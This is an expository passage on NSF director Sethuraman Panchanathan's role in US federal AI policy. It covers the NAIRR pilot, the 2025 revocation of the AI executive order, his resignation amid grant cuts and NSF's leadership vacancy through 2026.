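Panchanathan was more visible in this work than he had been on the Select Committee. He briefed reporters the day before the launch, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In February 2024, the journal *PNAS Nexus* published his editorial, *Envisioning the future of the AI research ecosystem*. That May, at a demonstration of the pilot for members of Congress, he argued that a full NAIRR could achieve much more, according to NSF.

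Panchanathan argued mainly for wider access, which he treated as a way to increase the supply of talent and ideas and so help the United States compete. At the launch he said the United States had to "create opportunities across the country" if it wanted to keep leading in AI research. In Bates's article he said the NAIRR was reaching people "regardless of geography or background". His emphasis on access was consistent with the vision for NSF he had described when he took office in 2020.

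Panchanathan said less about safety. His launch statement covered competitiveness, growth and international standards but not safety, although safe and trustworthy AI was the pilot's first research priority. He emphasized safety more later. NSF reported that at a White House conference in June 2024 he stressed the need to work together on "reliable and equitable AI", and in Bates's article he spoke of AI "for the greater good" and of a "trustworthy global AI ecosystem". In these statements he treated safety as a goal for researchers and did not discuss particular dangers or call for rules on AI companies, which would have been outside NSF's responsibilities.

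In Congress, Panchanathan spoke about AI mostly as part of NSF's budget. The House Science Committee held a hearing on the agency's priorities on May 16, 2024, where it planned to examine the pilot's progress, according to its *Oversight and Examination of the National Science Foundation's Priorities for 2025* (2024). Panchanathan warned that each cut would force NSF to turn down more proposals in AI and quantum research, as ExecutiveGov's *NSF Chief Sethuraman Panchanathan Defends Proposed $10.2B Agency Budget for FY2025* reported. A week later he made the case for the budget to a Senate subcommittee. His written testimony, *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2025 Funding Request* (Panchanathan, 2024), opens by citing AI as a field with new breakthroughs every day.

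On February 6, NSF sent Tess deBlanc-Knowles to testify at a House hearing on AI in science. She was a former co-chair of the Task Force and by then Panchanathan's special assistant for AI. Her written testimony, *Federal Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries* (deBlanc-Knowles, 2024), covers NSF's role in AI research.

At the May House hearing, Panchanathan defended the president's request of about $10.2 billion for NSF, as agency heads normally do. Daniel Reed, who testified beside him for the National Science Board, was freer to disagree with the White House and asked for more funding.

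## Revocation, resignation and the duties that remained, 2025–2026

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. NSF no longer had to carry out the ten tasks the order had given its director, and the White House AI Council lost its legal basis. The Initiative Act stayed in force because only Congress can repeal a statute. Panchanathan resigned three months later, and NSF has had no confirmed director since.

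### What the revocation changed

The effect on each body or duty depended on where it came from:

| Body or duty | Legal basis | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's ten tasks | 2023 executive order | No longer binding |
| White House AI Council | 2023 executive order | No legal basis |
| Select Committee, with NSF in the rotation | Initiative Act | Still required |
| Initiative Office | Initiative Act | Still required |
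| AI Research Institutes | Initiative Act | Still required, subject to funds |
| Strategic plan | Initiative Act | Update still due at least every three years |
| NAIRR pilot | 2023 executive order | Optional |

Under the U.S. Code, the initiative ends on January 1, 2031. The Act's spending ceilings for NSF ran only through fiscal 2025, so from October 2025 the agency still had its duties under the Act but no authorized sum for them. Congress can still fund such work, and often does.

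After January 2025, NSF could continue the NAIRR pilot or close it. The AI Research Institutes had a firmer legal basis in the Act, but it doesn't set a number of institutes, so NSF's failure to reach the order's target of four new ones no longer had any legal consequence.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide reach in effect as of July 2025. For NSF, GAO listed the network of institutes and two duties related to a scholarship program for students who go on to AI work in government. GAO's list still included Trump's 2019 order, which assigned the Select Committee to coordinate his first AI strategy.

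### AI planning in the new administration

On January 23, 2025, Trump ordered three White House advisers to produce an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The advisers covered science and technology, AI and cryptocurrency, and national security. They could bring in the heads of any agencies they considered relevant, according to the order's text on the legal reference site CustomsMobile. The order did not name the NSF director or give the Select Committee a role.

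NSF's name did appear on the request for public comments. The coordination office for federal computing research, which NSF hosts, issued the Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2025), dated February 6, on behalf of OSTP. It drew more than 10,000 responses. NSF's help was administrative, and there is no evidence that Panchanathan shaped the plan. He may have discussed it with Michael Kratsios, his fellow co-chair in 2020, whom the Senate confirmed as OSTP director on March 25. Panchanathan is not known to have commented publicly on the new administration's AI plans that spring.

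On April 23, Trump signed an order on AI in schools, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), which created a White House task force under the OSTP director. Panchanathan gained one more seat because the NSF director was a member by title, along with four Cabinet secretaries and three presidential advisers. He resigned the next day.

The order gave NSF until August 21, 2025, to take steps to prioritize research on AI in education. NSF also had to train teachers through its existing programs and help the Labor Department identify good AI courses and certificates. President Biden's order had included a similar request to NSF, so the April order restored part of what Trump had revoked in January. Kratsios led both the new task force and the Select Committee, whose work overlapped because the Act had already made the committee responsible for coordinating AI education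 across agencies.

### Cuts at NSF and Panchanathan's resignation

In February 2025, NSF dismissed 168 people, about a tenth of its staff, and later rehired about half of them. Some employees complained that Panchanathan had stayed away from the meetings where they learned of the dismissals. One employee called him "conveniently absent throughout this whole time" in an internal email obtained by Nextgov/FCW (*NSF director resigns*, 2025).

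On April 18, NSF announced the termination of more than 400 grants it linked to diversity programs or misinformation research. Zhang (2025), in *NSF Director Resigns Amid Mass Grant Cuts, Looming Layoffs*, reported that the arrival of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, appeared to have prompted the terminations. On a list researchers compiled themselves, NSF's division for computer and network systems was among the five divisions with the most cancelled grants.

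Panchanathan resigned on April 24, 16 months before the end of his term. In late 2024 he had said he planned to finish it, according to MeriTalk. In his public statement he gave only a general reason, that he had done everything he could for the agency and it was time for a new leader. He also said the country "must not lose our competitive edge", as Axios (2025) reported, which was also his main argument for the NAIRR. In a letter to staff he wrote that NSF had looked for further savings, and he asked for "a thoughtful approach to efficiencies and investments".

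The magazine *Science* gave a more specific explanation, in a passage that NASA Watch reproduced. It wrote that White House orders to accept a 55 percent cut to NSF's $9 billion budget and fire half of its 1,700 employees "may have been the final straws". An anonymous source told the magazine that Panchanathan had tried hard to present the agency positively, but knew he was losing the trust of scientists who feared for its future.

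*Science* was right about the scale of the cut. About a week later the White House proposed taking $4.7 billion from NSF, more than half its budget, and the agency ended another 344 grants the same day, according to Michigan Public (2025). Panchanathan's motive is less certain, since the evidence for it is the magazine's inference and one unnamed source. But the timing is consistent with that account, and he offered no other reason for abandoning his plan to stay.

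He is now at Arizona State University, where he worked before joining NSF. Hindustan Times' *Who is Sethuraman Panchanathan?* (2026) reported in September that he had won the National Academy of Engineering's Bueche Award. He is not known to have commented publicly on federal AI coordination since leaving office.

### NSF without a confirmed director

Brian Stone, NSF's chief of staff, took over on the day Panchanathan left. NSF describes him as "performing the duties of the NSF director", while press reports usually call him the acting director. NSF kept its place in the Select Committee's rotation during the vacancy, because the agency's representative does not have to be the director. Stone also inherited the director's work on the education order. In August 2025 NSF opened applications for the Presidential AI Challenge, a competition the order had created for students and teachers.

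Trump announced Jim O'Neill as his nominee for NSF director in February 2026. *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?* (Quinn, 2026) reports that O'Neill, a former health official and investor, would be the first director without a background in science or engineering. The Senate health committee scheduled a vote for November 18 without a hearing, and two Democratic senators objected in *Cantwell, Baldwin Call on Chair Cassidy to Hold Hearing for NSF Director* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

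The committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, called off the vote that morning. He was concerned that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science", according to SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026). Political Wire's *Bill Cassidy Cancels Vote On Trump Nominee* (2026) quotes a report by the news site STAT that called this a rejection. The nomination is formally still undecided, but little time remains before Democrats take control of Congress on January 3, 2027.

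Stone plans to leave at the end of 2026. *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026) reported on a staff memo in which NSF's leaders said they would work "closely with the White House" to find another acting director if the Senate had not confirmed O'Neill by January 1. The acting chief of staff, Rebecca Keiser, planned to leave at the end of October.

Physics Today reported staff cuts at NSF, a restructuring of its divisions and directorates, and a sharp reduction in "rotators", the scientists who work there temporarily to help set priorities and judge proposals. NSF staff had written parts of the Select Committee's reports and run the NAIRR pilot, so these losses may affect NSF's AI duties more than the lack of a director.

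### The Select Committee and the Initiative Office

By law, Kratsios became the Select Committee's permanent co-chair when he took over OSTP. He still led the office in July 2026, when he was the only witness listed for the House Science Committee's hearing on the next science budget, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). He also gave a speech as director in October, according to the White House. It is not known who holds the other co-chair position, or whether NSF has had a turn since Panchanathan left.

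GAO's September 2025 report is the best evidence that the committee survived. GAO listed the committee, with the Act's rotation still in place, along with the Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee and the Initiative Office.

GAO described these groups' assigned duties, relying partly on their charters and websites, and some of the material looks old. One of the subcommittee's listed duties, for example, was to bring AI into federal efforts to increase workforce diversity, at a time when the administration was cancelling grants for similar aims. OSTP declined to meet with GAO but gave written comments on the findings and could have pointed out if either body had closed, so both probably still existed formally in September 2025. GAO did not name a director of the Initiative Office or report any meetings of the committee, and it is unclear how active either has been since.

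NSF has also taken part in AI projects that began elsewhere in the government. Stone said in an NSF statement that the agency was "proud to join" OSTP and the Energy Department in the Genesis Mission, the administration's program on AI for science. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission.

Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, describes a wider shift of NSF's interagency role to other departments over twenty years. Widder, a career advocate for the agency, argues that its standing in the executive branch "collapsed" while the congressional committees that control its money continued to defend it. On AI, NSF had already lost its fixed position as co-chair in 2021, before the cuts. Congress seems to have resisted the proposed budget cut, since Quinn still put NSF's usual budget at $9 billion in November 2026.

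### The overdue strategic plan

The Select Committee published its last strategic plan in May 2023. The Act allows at most three years between plans, so the next was due by May 2026, or by January 2026 if the three years run from the Act's original deadline.

On April 29, 2025, five days after Panchanathan resigned, the NSF-hosted computing office asked the public, on OSTP's behalf, how to rewrite "the previous administration's" plan, according to the Federal Register (2025). The comment period lasted a month. FedScoop reported that OSTP would also use the 10,000 responses it had already received for the Action Plan.

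The White House published the Action Plan on July 23, 2025. It recommended that OSTP lead work on a new strategic plan for research, so it could not itself count as the missing update. *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing, still described the update as a recommendation in January 2026. NITRD, the computing research program, says on its website that the new plan "will map out" federal research over the next three to five years. No replacement appears to have come out by early December 2026, which makes the update at least six months late. The 2023 plan, which lists Panchanathan as a rotating co-chair, is therefore still the most recent one.

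The House committee held the January hearing partly to prepare a bill reauthorizing the Initiative Act. A new law could change the rotation or NSF's duties before 2031.

### The NAIRR after the pilot

The NAIRR fared better than most of the 2023 order after the change of administration. The Action Plan recommended building on the pilot's partnerships with technology companies and preparing for a lasting resource. NSF then invited proposals for a NAIRR Operations Center, a step toward the outside operator that the Task Force had wanted.

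The Action Plan also recommended other work for NSF, without the fixed deadlines of the 2023 order. It suggested that NSF, the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology invest in laboratories that scientists can operate remotely with AI. NSF offered up to $100 million for a network of them. The plan also recommended that NSF prioritize research on how AI systems work, how to keep them under human control and how to protect them from attack. Research on AI safety, an early priority of the NAIRR pilot, therefore also continued after the revocation.

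The largest new NSF commitment to shared AI tools that the House committee described was a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open AI models for science. NSF is contributing $75 million, and the chip company NVIDIA, one of the pilot's donors, is contributing $77 million. The combined $152 million is about a fifth of what the Task Force had proposed for a single round of computing and data purchases.

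The pilot's planned two years ended in January 2026. The CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law, was reintroduced in Congress in 2025 but had not passed by the January hearing. NSF was still building the NAIRR, though no law required it to.
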